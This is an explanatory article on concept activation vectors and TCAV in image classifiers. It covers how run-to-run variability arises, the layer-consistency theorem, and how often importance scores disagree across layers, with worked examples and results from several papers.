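# Layer choice and run-to-run variability of concept activation vectors

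## What is a concept activation vector, and which choices go into one?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept people can name, such as "striped". Researchers use CAVs to estimate how much a concept affects a network's predictions, for instance whether an image classifier relies on stripes to label a photograph "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs and a scoring procedure, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers and to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina.

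To get a CAV for "striped", an analyst picks a layer, gathers example images and trains a small classifier on them. Changing any of these choices gives a different vector and sometimes a different answer about zebras, so a network has no single fixed CAV for "striped". CAVs are widely used, but Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found only a few works that systematically examine the method's basic properties and limits.

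### Layers, activations and gradients

An image classifier passes a picture's pixel values through a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations for that picture. The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The activations in earlier layers have no labels. A layer with 500 activations represents each picture as a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the training data doesn't label any direction in that space as "striped".

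The gradient measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect a logit. It has one entry per activation. An entry of 2 means that raising the corresponding activation by 0.01, with the others held fixed, raises the logit by about 0.02. The gradient usually differs from picture to picture because later layers contain non-linear steps, whose response to a small change depends on the current activations.

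### The procedure

The analyst starts with a set of concept examples, which show the concept, and a comparison set of random examples, usually drawn from the training data. The concept examples need not come from the network's training data. For a test on the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

The analyst runs both sets through the network up to one chosen layer and records the activations there. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a layer produces a grid of positions with multiple channels at each. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one long list, so a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives 100,352 activations per picture.

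The next step is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the intercept), and assigns the input to the concept if the sum is above zero. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary. The CAV is the vector of the classifier's weights, which is normal (perpendicular) to this boundary and points to the concept side. These classifiers seldom separate the two sets perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives their typical accuracy as 80 to 95%.

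The remaining steps concern the class under study, here zebras. Write h(x) for the activations of input x at the chosen layer, g for the rest of the network from that layer to the zebra logit, and v for the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the input is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

that is, the gradient at that input multiplied entry by entry with the CAV and summed. It gives the rate at which the zebra logit rises when the activations move a little in the direction of the concept. Saliency maps, an older technique, use the same kind of derivative for single pixels; here a direction with a human label takes the pixel's place.

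The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures).

The TCAV score runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so a picture with sensitivity 0.001 counts as much as one with sensitivity 10. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that depends on magnitude instead.

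### An example by hand

Suppose a layer has only two units. Two striped pictures give the activations (5, 3) and (5, 5), and two random pictures give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The simplest way to compute a CAV for stripes is to subtract the mean of the random activations, (1, 1), from the mean of the striped activations, (5, 4). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a CAV of length 1, (0.8, 0.6).

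The class has four zebra pictures, A to D, each with its own gradient. For picture A, the gradient is (1, 0.5) and the sensitivity is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.10. The third column of the table lists the sensitivities for all four pictures. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4 = 0.75.

| Zebra picture | Gradient | Sensitivity, CAV (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity, CAV (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
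| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| C | (1, −1.2) | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Suppose we draw two different random pictures, with activations (0, 0) and (2, 0), and keep everything else the same. Their mean is (1, 0), so the difference becomes (4, 4) and the new CAV is (0.71, 0.71). The new vector is about 8 degrees from the old one, and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.99. Yet the sensitivity of picture C changes sign, and the score drops by 0.25.

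Picture C's gradient is almost at right angles to the CAV, so turning the CAV 3 degrees in the right direction is enough to flip C. Picture A would flip only after a turn of about 80 degrees. How far a score can move therefore depends on how many of the class's pictures resemble C, and the CAV alone does not show how many do.

### The null score and repeated runs

Whether 0.75 is high depends on what a meaningless vector would score. Kim and colleagues point out that the procedure returns a CAV even when the "concept" is a random set of pictures. This is unsurprising, because with 240 pictures and 100,352 activations, some flat boundary will almost always separate any half of the pictures from the other half.

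The baseline is the null score, which is the mean TCAV score of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. Nicolson and colleagues compute it for each layer and report that it is often very close to 0.5. This is expected because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector, which flips every sign and turns a score of 0.6 into 0.4, so the two orders average to 0.5. The null score can still differ somewhat from 0.5 if it is computed from a limited number of random pairs, each in one order. In the worked example, a null score of 0.5 would mean that the first sample of random pictures suggests stripes favour "zebra" and the second suggests no consistent effect.

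Kim and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a single CAV. They propose many runs, typically 500, each of which trains a CAV with a new set of random examples and computes its score. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction for testing multiple hypotheses. In their experiments on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" initially scored high for zebras at one layer but failed the test. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of the random-against-random vectors, at a significance threshold of 0.01, instead of assuming a baseline of 0.5.

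The multi-run score is the average of the scores over the runs. Wenkmann and Garreau fix a total of R random examples and split them into s separate subsets, so each run uses N = R/s random examples and the same n concept examples. With R = 2,000 and s = 10, each run has 200 random examples. For the two drawings in the worked example, the multi-run score is (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 0.625.

Following the original advice would take 60,000 random pictures, at 120 per run for 500 runs without overlap. The usage example in the code repository for *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* sets the number of random experiments to 2. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it may look. If scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, 500 runs give a clearly significant result (t of about 3.4), but over 40% of single runs would fall below 0.5 if the scores were roughly bell-shaped.

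### Where choice and chance enter

The first choice is the layer, because every later step depends on it. CAVs from different layers are vectors in different spaces, often with different numbers of entries, and their scores can contradict each other. Some layers are unusable because no non-linear step follows them. The gradient, and therefore the sensitivity, is then the same for every input, so each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

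Concept examples are usually scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau report an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images. When they varied the size of the concept set, larger sets generally made both the CAV and the sensitivities more stable. They add that a large set can still represent the concept badly.

The random examples are the most visible source of chance in a CAV, but the analyst also chooses how many to draw and from what population. The choice of population can change what the vector represents. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for clinical features of skin lesions on a melanoma classifier. With random images as the comparison set, the concept classifiers reached accuracies of only 50 to 65%. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as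 regular and irregular vascular structures, were often the most similar to each other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison set caused this, and they trusted neither version. The comparison set can also consist of other concepts (stripes against dots and meshes, for example), which Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV.

Analysts usually hold back some examples to measure the classifier's accuracy, so the split between training and test data is another random choice. Captum, an open-source library that implements TCAV, lets users set the share of examples held back, according to its documentation page *Concept-based Interpretability*.

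Another choice is the classifier, and three methods are common. Logistic regression fits weights that best predict the probability that an example belongs to the concept set. A linear support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, while penalising examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Difference of means, used in the worked example, subtracts the average random activation from the average concept activation and needs no training. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times for this method. On the first four pictures of the worked example, a support vector machine that allows no errors would give (0.83, 0.55), which is about 3 degrees from the difference of means and produces the same score of 0.75.

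Each recipe has further settings. On a small network that predicts income from census records, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the scaling of the activations, the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the optimiser and the classifier's random starting point. Stronger regularisation made the CAVs vary less, and scaling considerably changed the spread of the sensitivities. The starting point hardly mattered. They conclude that the random examples are the main source of instability and that the other settings mostly change how large it is. This seems plausible for image networks too, but these comparisons come from one small model.

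The last choice is the network seed, the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Two copies of a classifier that differ only in their seeds can reach the same accuracy with different activations, and each CAV is specific to one copy. TCAV requires no retraining, which Kim and colleagues count among its advantages, so the usual repeated runs don't measure variation from the network seed. Five hundred runs with new random examples keep the network, layer and concept examples fixed, so a narrow spread of scores across them is not evidence that another layer or another trained copy would give the same score.

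### A changed vector and a changed score

The vector and the score can change by very different amounts. In the worked example, the vector barely changed but the score fell by a third. The score can also stay nearly the same when the vector changes, as a small run in Captum's tutorial *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model* illustrates. The run compares 120 striped pictures with two different random sets of 120 and scores 50 zebra pictures at three layers of GoogLeNet. With the first random set, the score is 1.00 at all three layers. With the second, it is 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98, so at two layers the result changed for one zebra picture out of 50.

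Captum also prints an aggregate that keeps the magnitudes of the sensitivities. At the middle layer, that aggregate fell from 2.20 to 1.08 between the two random sets, while the score stayed at 1.00. The zebra images, the network and the layer were the same both times, so the CAV's direction, length or both must have changed.

Researchers who add a CAV to a model's activations to steer its output, or use one to remove a bias, need a stable vector whether or not the score is stable. Researchers who rank concepts by importance need a stable score. Wenkmann and Garreau measure the stability of the vector and the score separately for this reason, and they find that using more random examples per run reliably makes the vector more stable but does not always do the same for the score.

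## Does a concept's vector mean the same thing in different layers?

An analyst can compare CAVs from two runs at the same layer by the angle between them, because matching entries refer to the same unit. This comparison does not work across layers. For example, in ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, a block in the third stage outputs 200,704 activations per picture and a block in the fourth stage outputs 100,352, so the angle between their CAVs is undefined.

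Even if two layers have the same number of units, their axes differ, so their vectors can't be compared directly. Suppose the two-unit layer from the worked example feeds another two-unit layer, and the step between them rotates every point by 90 degrees, so that (p, q) becomes (−q, p). The stripe vector (0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0, as it would be for unrelated directions, yet adding the first vector before the rotation gives the same activations as adding the second after it. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate compression network for each layer before comparing CAVs from different layers.

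### A definition based on effects

Nicolson and colleagues compare what the two vectors do to the network instead of comparing their entries. Write a for the activations of an input at the earlier layer, f for the part of the network between the two layers, v₁ for the concept's vector at the earlier layer and v₂ for its vector at the later one. The pair has layer consistency if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input.

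The left side is the result of adding the earlier layer's stripe vector and then running the network up to the later layer, while the right side is the result of running the network to the later layer first and then adding that layer's stripe vector. If the two results always match, the rest of the network receives the same input either way, so its output is the same. Nicolson and colleagues then count the two vectors as having the same meaning for the model.

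This condition is demanding because it must hold for every input. The activations a differ between images while v₁ and v₂ are fixed, so f must map the addition of v₁ in the earlier layer to the same shift v₂ in the later layer, whatever the value of a.

### One unit that fails

The non-linear step in most image classifiers is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let f be a single ReLU and v₁ = 1.

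| Activation a | f(a) | f(a + 1) | Shift at the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No layer-consistent v₂ exists, because it would have to equal 1, 0.5 and 0 at once. Nicolson and colleagues state that, for ReLUs, consistency fails if adding the vector turns a unit on or off. The first and last rows show that it can fail without any switching. The unit stays on at a = 2 and off at a = −2, and the two shifts still differ. Consistency therefore fails if a unit is on for one picture and off for another, as most units in a trained network are.

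The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, is worse in this respect because no part of it is straight. Adding 1 to the input a raises the output by 0.23 at a = 0 but by 0.03 at a = 3. Nicolson and colleagues prove that no non-zero pair of vectors is layer-consistent across a sigmoid.

If f is linear, so that f(a) = Ma for a matrix M, then f(a + v₁) = Ma + Mv₁, and the shift in the later layer is Mv₁ for every a. This also holds if f adds a constant, because the constant cancels in f(a + v₁) − f(a).

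### The linear-plus-periodic theorem

Linear maps are almost the only functions that pass. Nicolson and colleagues prove this for any continuous and differentiable f, starting from the definition rearranged:

v₂ = f(a + v₁) − f(a).

The left side does not depend on a, so its derivative with respect to a is zero. The derivative of the right side must then be zero too, which gives

f′(a + v₁) = f′(a).

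The slope of f therefore repeats every time a moves by v₁. A repeating slope consists of its average over one period, M, and a remainder that averages to zero. Integrating the average gives a linear term, and integrating the remainder gives a function p that itself repeats with period v₁:

f(a) = p(a) + Ma + b.

Substituting this into the definition cancels p and the constant b, leaving v₂ = Mv₁. A purely periodic f would make v₂ zero, and a zero vector has no direction, so f must have a linear part with Mv₁ non-zero.

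The same result follows without calculus, which helps because a ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are a consistent pair. Choose any matrix M with Mv₁ = v₂ and define p(a) = f(a) − Ma. Then p(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ − Ma − v₂ = p(a), so p repeats with period v₁.

An example of the periodic case is f(a) = a + sin(2πa) with v₁ = 1. The wave completes one full cycle each time a increases by 1, so the output rises by exactly 1. In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) grants that a network could in principle approximate such a function but thinks its period is unlikely to coincide with a CAV. Even if it did, TCAV would not necessarily benefit, because the TCAV score depends on the slope of the function, and at a = 0.5 the slope is 1 − 2π, about −5.3. That input would have a negative sensitivity at the earlier layer and a positive one at the later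 layer, although the vectors satisfy the definition exactly.

The theorem is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it constrains f only along v₁. The function f(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + ReLU(a₂) is not linear, but adding (1, 0) to its input always raises its output by 1. A network with many non-linear steps could therefore have a layer-consistent pair for a concept whose direction avoids them. A CAV with 200,704 entries, most of them non-zero, is unlikely to avoid them, and only measurement can show whether the resulting failure is large or negligible.

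### The experiment with "striped"

Nicolson and colleagues measure the failure with the consistency error, the length of the gap between the two sides of the definition:

error = ‖f(a + v₁) − (f(a) + v₂)‖.

A raw CAV has an arbitrary length, so it is rescaled before being added to the activations. The added vector has length γ times the average length of the activations at that layer, where γ is typically 0.01. If activations at a layer have an average length of 200, the added vector has length 2. This keeps the altered activations close to those the network normally produces and makes the additions comparable across layers.

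The main experiment uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the concept "striped" at the penultimate convolutional layer. The earlier vector v₁ is always an ordinary CAV. For the later vector they try five alternatives:

| Later vector v₂ | How they obtain it | Consistency error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised CAV | Start from a trained CAV and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise the error | Lowest, but above zero |
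| Concept CAV | Train on striped pictures as usual, with a different random set from v₁ | Above the optimised CAV, below random CAVs |
| Projected CAV | Pass v₁ itself through f | Above zero |
| Random CAV | Train on one random set against another | Above the concept CAV |
| Random direction | Draw each entry at random and rescale to length 1 | Serves as an upper baseline |

The paper plots the error distributions but describes only their ordering in words, so readers have to estimate the size of the gaps from the plots.

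The optimised vector is the most informative of the five because it tests whether the striped CAV has a layer-consistent partner that the classifier missed. Gradient descent never reached zero error, and searches that began from different CAVs ended at nearly identical errors, so a much better vector is unlikely to exist. The remaining error therefore comes from the network between the layers. In the ReLU table, the best single compromise, v₂ = 0.5, still leaves an average error of a third over the three inputs.

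This holds for the particular v₁ and pictures in the experiment, and a non-zero error floor can still be small. An error equal to 2% of the shift would violate the definition but matter little in practice. Nicolson and colleagues also plot the error relative to the size of the added vector, which is more useful.

The projected CAV is weaker evidence. Its non-zero error is a sign that f does not preserve vector addition, but a constant term alone can cause that. For example, if f(a) = 2a + 3 and v₁ = 1, then adding v₁ to any input shifts the output by 2. The consistent vector in the later layer is therefore 2, but f(v₁) = 5. ResNet blocks contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations and adds constants, so some of the projected error may not come from non-linearity.

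A concept CAV can also have a lower error than the random vectors without closely matching the true shift. If the true shift and the candidate v₂ both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the error is √(2 − 2c). A vector at right angles to the shift has an error of 1.41, and one with c = 0.2 has an error of 1.26. Adding no vector gives an error of 1, so a CAV improves on that only if c is above 0.5. The lower error of concept CAVs does show that they share something across layers, as Nicolson and colleagues conclude, but the resemblance could be weak.

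To check whether the result depended on the scaling, they fixed γ at 0.01 for the earlier layer and varied it from 0 to 0.02 for the later one. The error was lowest at a value other than 0.01, but not substantially lower. The improvement was larger for ordinary CAVs than for optimised ones, as one would expect if ordinary CAVs point partly in the wrong direction, since a shorter step then adds less error.

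They repeated the measurements with other concepts and layers, and on a small network trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset they built from images of coloured and textured shapes. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the error fell from the first block of the third stage to the last, then rose at the first block of the fourth. A jump there is plausible because the fourth stage begins by halving the grid's height and width and doubling the channels. The order of the layers by error was roughly the same for every type of vector, which suggests that the error level depends more on the layer than on the method of finding the vector.

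### Why an ordinary CAV may miss the best partner

The gap between the concept CAV and the optimised CAV could have at least two causes besides non-linearity. One is chance, since the two concept CAVs come from different random sets. The other is what a classifier's weights represent.

Layer consistency treats a CAV as a displacement added to the activations. A classifier's weights determine how the activations are combined into a decision, and weights and displacements change differently when a layer rescales its units. Suppose f multiplies the second unit by 10 and leaves the first unchanged. A classifier with weights (0.8, 0.6) at the earlier layer makes the same decisions as one with weights (0.8, 0.06) at the later layer, because the larger activation needs a smaller weight. The displacement (0.8, 0.6), however, becomes (0.8, 6). The two vectors at the later layer are about 78 degrees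 apart, even though the network is linear and has no randomness.

A difference of means does not have this problem. When f is linear, the later difference of means is exactly M times the earlier one, so the two vectors are layer-consistent. Neither experiment described here includes difference of means, so they don't show how much of the measured inconsistency it would remove. The second experiment offers a hint, because it tests vectors built from differences between activations.

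### The error through a vision transformer

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) proposes an alternative to the CAV. To get a vector from one concept to another, Walker finds pairs of activations, one from each concept, that lie closest to each other across the boundary, then scales the difference between the activations in each pair to length 1. The concept boundary vector is the direction most similar, on average, to these differences.

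Walker measured the consistency error on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. The concepts are the categories, so a vector might lead from "bird" to "aeroplane". The activations come from a single summary element of the sequence at each layer. They have the same number of dimensions at every layer, but the steps between layers are still non-linear.

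Boundary vectors were typically more consistent than CAVs between layers 10 and 11. This fits the argument about displacements, although Walker argues for boundary vectors because they fit the geometry between concepts more closely. Boundary vectors may also benefit from being easier to fit in later layers, where there are fewer pairs. Walker notes that they could overfit to those few pairs but finds on further checks that they still represent the relation between the concepts.

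Walker shows that, for four pairs of categories, the error peaked at layers 5 and 6 and then fell towards its minimum in later layers. The pattern was usually clearest for the boundary vectors. The proposed explanation is that early layers organise pictures by broad, stable features, middle layers separate finer details, and later layers refine them. When Walker trained a classifier on each layer's activations, it could tell the categories apart with relatively high accuracy by layer 6.

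That check finds the depth at which the categories become separable, but it does not show that separating fine details causes the peak, since accuracy could rise by layer 6 for many reasons. The scaling is also a concern. Walker follows the convention of Nicolson and colleagues, but the printed formula has no factor of 0.01, so the added vector would be as long as an average activation. If the experiment used that formula, it tested the network far from its normal activations, where inconsistency is easier to produce. With or without that factor, the added vector grows with the activations, so layers with longer activations can show larger errors for that reason alone. Dividing each layer's error by that of an optimised vector, as Nicolson and colleagues do in some plots, would make the layers easier to compare.

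### How much the strict definition matters for scores

Any network with useful non-linear steps will almost certainly fail a test that requires the same shift for every input. Nicolson and colleagues find the result unsurprising because representations become more complex in later layers. The theorem rules out exact equivalence between layers, which matters because people often speak of "the" stripe direction of a model. But it is little help in predicting how much two TCAV scores will differ.

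By the chain rule, the sensitivities at both layers use the same gradient, taken at the later layer. At the later layer, the sensitivity is the dot product of this gradient with v₂. At the earlier layer, it is the dot product of this gradient with the rate at which the later activations change as a moves along v₁, and this rate can differ from picture to picture. The two scores agree whenever these two products have the same sign for each picture, even if their sizes are very different, so layer consistency is not necessary for matching scores.

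Non-linearity can still change a TCAV score when the concept stays the same. Suppose the output of the single ReLU above is the logit, v₁ = v₂ = 1, and two pictures have a = 2 and a = −2. At the later layer, both pictures have a sensitivity of 1, so the TCAV score is 1.0. At the earlier layer, the sensitivities are 1 and 0, because the unit is off for the second picture, so the score is 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues define a TCAV layer consistency score to measure how often such disagreements occur in real networks.

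### Different aspects of one concept?

From their results, Nicolson and colleagues speculate that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept. TCAV scores from two layers could then disagree because they test the class against two versions of "striped". Their main evidence is a set of images they generated to match each CAV. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly changed an image to increase the dot product between its activations and the vector. For the concept "car", the images for earlier layers contained many square, box-like objects and nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars.

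These pictures fit the interpretation, but Nicolson and colleagues describe them as qualitative evidence. An image that maximises a dot product may also exaggerate whatever the layer responds to most easily, and early layers respond to simple shapes regardless of the concept. The consistency error can't show whether the vector means the same thing in both layers either, because it would be above zero even if the network carried exactly the same information about stripes in both but encoded it non-linearly in the second.

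A more direct test would use pictures that contain some of the supposed components but not others. If the early "car" vector represents boxes, photographs of crates and cupboards should score high along it and low along the later vector. Adding the early vector to a picture's activations should also raise the logits for classes of other box-shaped objects more than adding the later one does.

One could also rank the same pictures at each of two layers by the dot product of their activations with that layer's CAV, then compare the rankings. This works even if the layers have different dimensions, since each layer gives one number per picture. If the layers represent the same aspect of a concept, the rankings should agree about as well as those from two runs at a single layer. Clearly lower agreement would support Nicolson and colleagues' interpretation, provided the classifiers at both layers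 separate the concept equally well.

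## How often do importance scores change from layer to layer?

### Why two layers can disagree

By the chain rule, a picture's sensitivities at two layers depend on the same gradient, ∇g, taken at the later layer. The sensitivity is ∇g · v₂ at the later layer and ∇g · Jv₁ at the earlier one, where J is the Jacobian of f, the part of the network between the layers, evaluated for that picture. The entry of J in row i and column j is the rate at which unit i of the later layer changes when unit j of the earlier layer changes.

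The two TCAV scores will usually be close if v₂ points in nearly the same direction as Jv₁ for most pictures of the class, but they can be far apart otherwise.

Suppose f turns the activations (p, q) into (ReLU(p + q), ReLU(p − q)), and v₁ is (0.8, 0.6). For a picture that leaves both ReLUs on, Jv₁ is (1.4, 0.2). Suppose also that the classifier at the later layer gives v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which is 45 degrees from Jv₁. Two such pictures, E and F, then give these sensitivities:

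| Picture | Gradient at the later layer | Sensitivity, earlier layer | Sensitivity, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| F | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| TCAV score | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both pictures have the same Jacobian, so the disagreement over F comes from the classifier alone. Non-linear steps add a second cause because they can make the Jacobian differ between pictures. Jv₁ is (1.4, 0.2) when both ReLUs are on, (1.4, 0) when only the second is off, and (0, 0.2) when only the first is off, and no single v₂ can match all three.

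If gradients pointed in every direction equally often, the share of pictures whose sensitivity changes sign between layers would be the angle between Jv₁ and v₂ divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 45 degrees would give a quarter of the pictures. The TCAV score would barely move, because about as many pictures would switch from negative to positive as from positive to negative. But the gradients for one class are unlikely to spread evenly, since they all measure effects on the same logit. If they cluster, many pictures can switch in the same direction. At a layer with no non-linear step after it, all the gradients are identical, so the whole class switches together.

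### Contradictions in a synthetic dataset and in photographs

When a concept's importance score for a photograph class differs between two layers, it is hard to tell which score is wrong, because nobody knows for certain which concepts the network uses. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements partly to solve this problem. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures. Its classes are combinations of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and an image can belong to several classes at once.

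A network must separate the concepts and combine them correctly to get all of these classes right. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers on the standard version, and it reached a validation accuracy of 99.98%. They therefore know which concepts should raise each class's logit.

For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence when measured at the fourth convolutional layer (layers.3) and a negative influence at the fifth (layers.4). The classifiers for shape concepts had test accuracies above 93% at each layer tested, so neither layer seems to lack the concept. The negative influence fits the ground truth better, since a cross is not a square and should either lower the logit or leave it unchanged. Nicolson and colleagues say only that the contradiction makes it difficult to draw a conclusion. Their caution is reasonable, because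 the class definitions determine what the network must output, but not how its logit responds to a small step along a vector in a middle layer.

The second case is "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At the block layer4.1, the second of three in the last stage, the scores suggest that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely. Scores at earlier layers suggest that these classes are not sensitive to stripes, although the classifiers' accuracy was above 96% at every layer tested. Leopards have spots rather than stripes, so the vector at layer4.1 may represent something broader, such as patterned fur.

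Nicolson and colleagues found a reversal in their melanoma classifier too. The concept "ruler", a possible confounder in photographs of skin lesions, scored above the null score at layer3.4 and below it at layer4.2. The concept classifiers at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either layer. However, layer4.2 is the last block. If the melanoma network has the standard ResNet-50 ending, each CAV there scores exactly 0 or 1, and a mean below the null score only means that more CAVs scored 0 than 1.

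Many of the medical concepts in the same network had consistent scores across layers, even though Nicolson and colleagues did not trust the vectors used to compute them. Agreement between layers is therefore not enough to validate a CAV.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that high classifier accuracy is not enough either, using 148 object concepts in a ResNet-50. They trained an ordinary classifier for each concept and collected pictures without the concept that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second classifier to recognise those mistakes, using no examples of the concept. On held-out pictures, the ordinary classifiers detected the concept with an average accuracy of 81%, and the second ones with 74%. The mean cosine similarity between the vectors of each concept's two classifiers was 0.62.

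Two accurate classifiers at different layers could therefore rely on different features that accompany stripes, which would give v₁ and v₂ different meanings. This explanation is less convincing for "cross", because the Elements generator combines shapes with colours and textures at random.

### The TCAV layer consistency score

To find out how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues define a TCAV layer consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class:

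consistency score = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the null score − 0.5)|.

They describe it as a measure of agreement among significant scores, so layers that fail the significance test should not count. If four of five layers score above the null, the result is 2 × |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.6. If two of four do, it is 0. Because of the absolute value, one of five also gives 0.6, since both are four-to-one splits. Unlike the consistency error, this score compares the conclusions an analyst would draw.

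The Elements experiment used a simpler version of the dataset with ten concepts (three colours, four shapes and three textures) and 69 classes, which gives 690 concept-class pairs. The ImageNet experiment used 16 concepts and six classes, which gives 96 pairs, and covered the eight ResNet-50 blocks from layer3.0 to layer4.1.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Concept–class pairs | 690 | 96 |
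| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

A mean of 0.868 on ImageNet implies that, on average, 93% of the layers counted for a pair were on the same side of the null score, so an analyst who picked one of these layers at random would get the minority answer about 7% of the time. On Elements, the figures are 92% and 8%. The disagreements are concentrated in certain pairs. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest (a score of 0.5 or less) for about one pair in seven on ImageNet and almost one in four on Elements.

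The share of pairs with a score of exactly 0 understates how often the layers split almost evenly, because an odd number of layers can't split in half. Nicolson and colleagues report that 7 of the 96 ImageNet pairs scored below 0.2, including the 2 that scored 0. With at most eight layers, the only possible score between 0 and 0.2 is 0.14, from a four-to-three split. Counting these near-ties raises the share of ImageNet pairs with no clear majority from 2% to 7%. Full contradiction is still uncommon, but partial disagreement is frequent enough that drawing a conclusion from one layer is risky.

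The score also depends on how many layers are used to compute it. If eight layers fell above or below the null score at random, the expected score would be 0.27. With three layers it would be 0.5, and with a single layer it is always 1. The two means are therefore not strictly comparable, and pairs with few significant layers raise both.

This can hide inconsistency in cases like "striped" and "tiger", which is one of Nicolson and colleagues' two main examples. If layer4.1 has a significant score and the earlier layers do not, only layer4.1 counts, and the pair gets a perfect 1. Also reporting the share of layers with significant scores would reveal such cases.

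The score also ignores how far each TCAV score is from the null score. Significant TCAV scores of 0.55 and 0.98 count as full agreement, while 0.48 and 0.52 count as full contradiction if the null score lies between them.

The sample is small, with one small convolutional network and one ResNet-50. The ImageNet pairs include unlikely combinations, such as "waterfall" and "academic gown". Nicolson and colleagues also show inconsistent scores for the classes "car wheel", "dock", "sidewalk" and "lionfish", but they chose these classes as examples, so the results don't help estimate how often scores are inconsistent.

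### Agreement with the penultimate layer

A newer paper, *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026), covers more networks and takes into account how much the scores differ. It compares the TCAV scores at each layer with those at the penultimate layer, which in its image networks is the average-pooling layer before the final linear step. Its agreement score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. For example, TCAV scores of 0.9 and 0.6 have an agreement of 0.7.

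They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 on faces, skin lesions, synthetic shapes and ImageNet photographs. They computed CAVs with a linear support vector machine and with a formula that reduces to the difference of means. The results for ResNet-50 on two of the datasets are:

| Layer | ImageNet, support vector machine | ImageNet, difference of means | Skin lesions, support vector machine | Skin lesions, difference of means |
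|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 |
| layer4.1 | 0.932 | 0.662 | 0.735 | 0.998 |
| layer4.0 | 0.795 | 0.631 | 0.756 | 0.989 |
| layer3.5 | 0.540 | 0.352 | 0.678 | 0.903 |
| layer3.4 | 0.443 | 0.244 | 0.708 | 0.885 |

The first row separates the two causes of disagreement, non-linearity between layers and the fitting of the vectors. Only averaging, a linear step, lies between layer4.2 and the pooling layer, so difference of means should give identical scores at both layers. The scores match to three decimals here and on faces, but agreement on synthetic shapes is 0.955. With the support vector machine, agreement at layer4.2 ranges from 0.762 to 0.950 across the four datasets. Non-linearity can't explain this disagreement, so it must come from the fitting of the vectors, including chance in the random examples.

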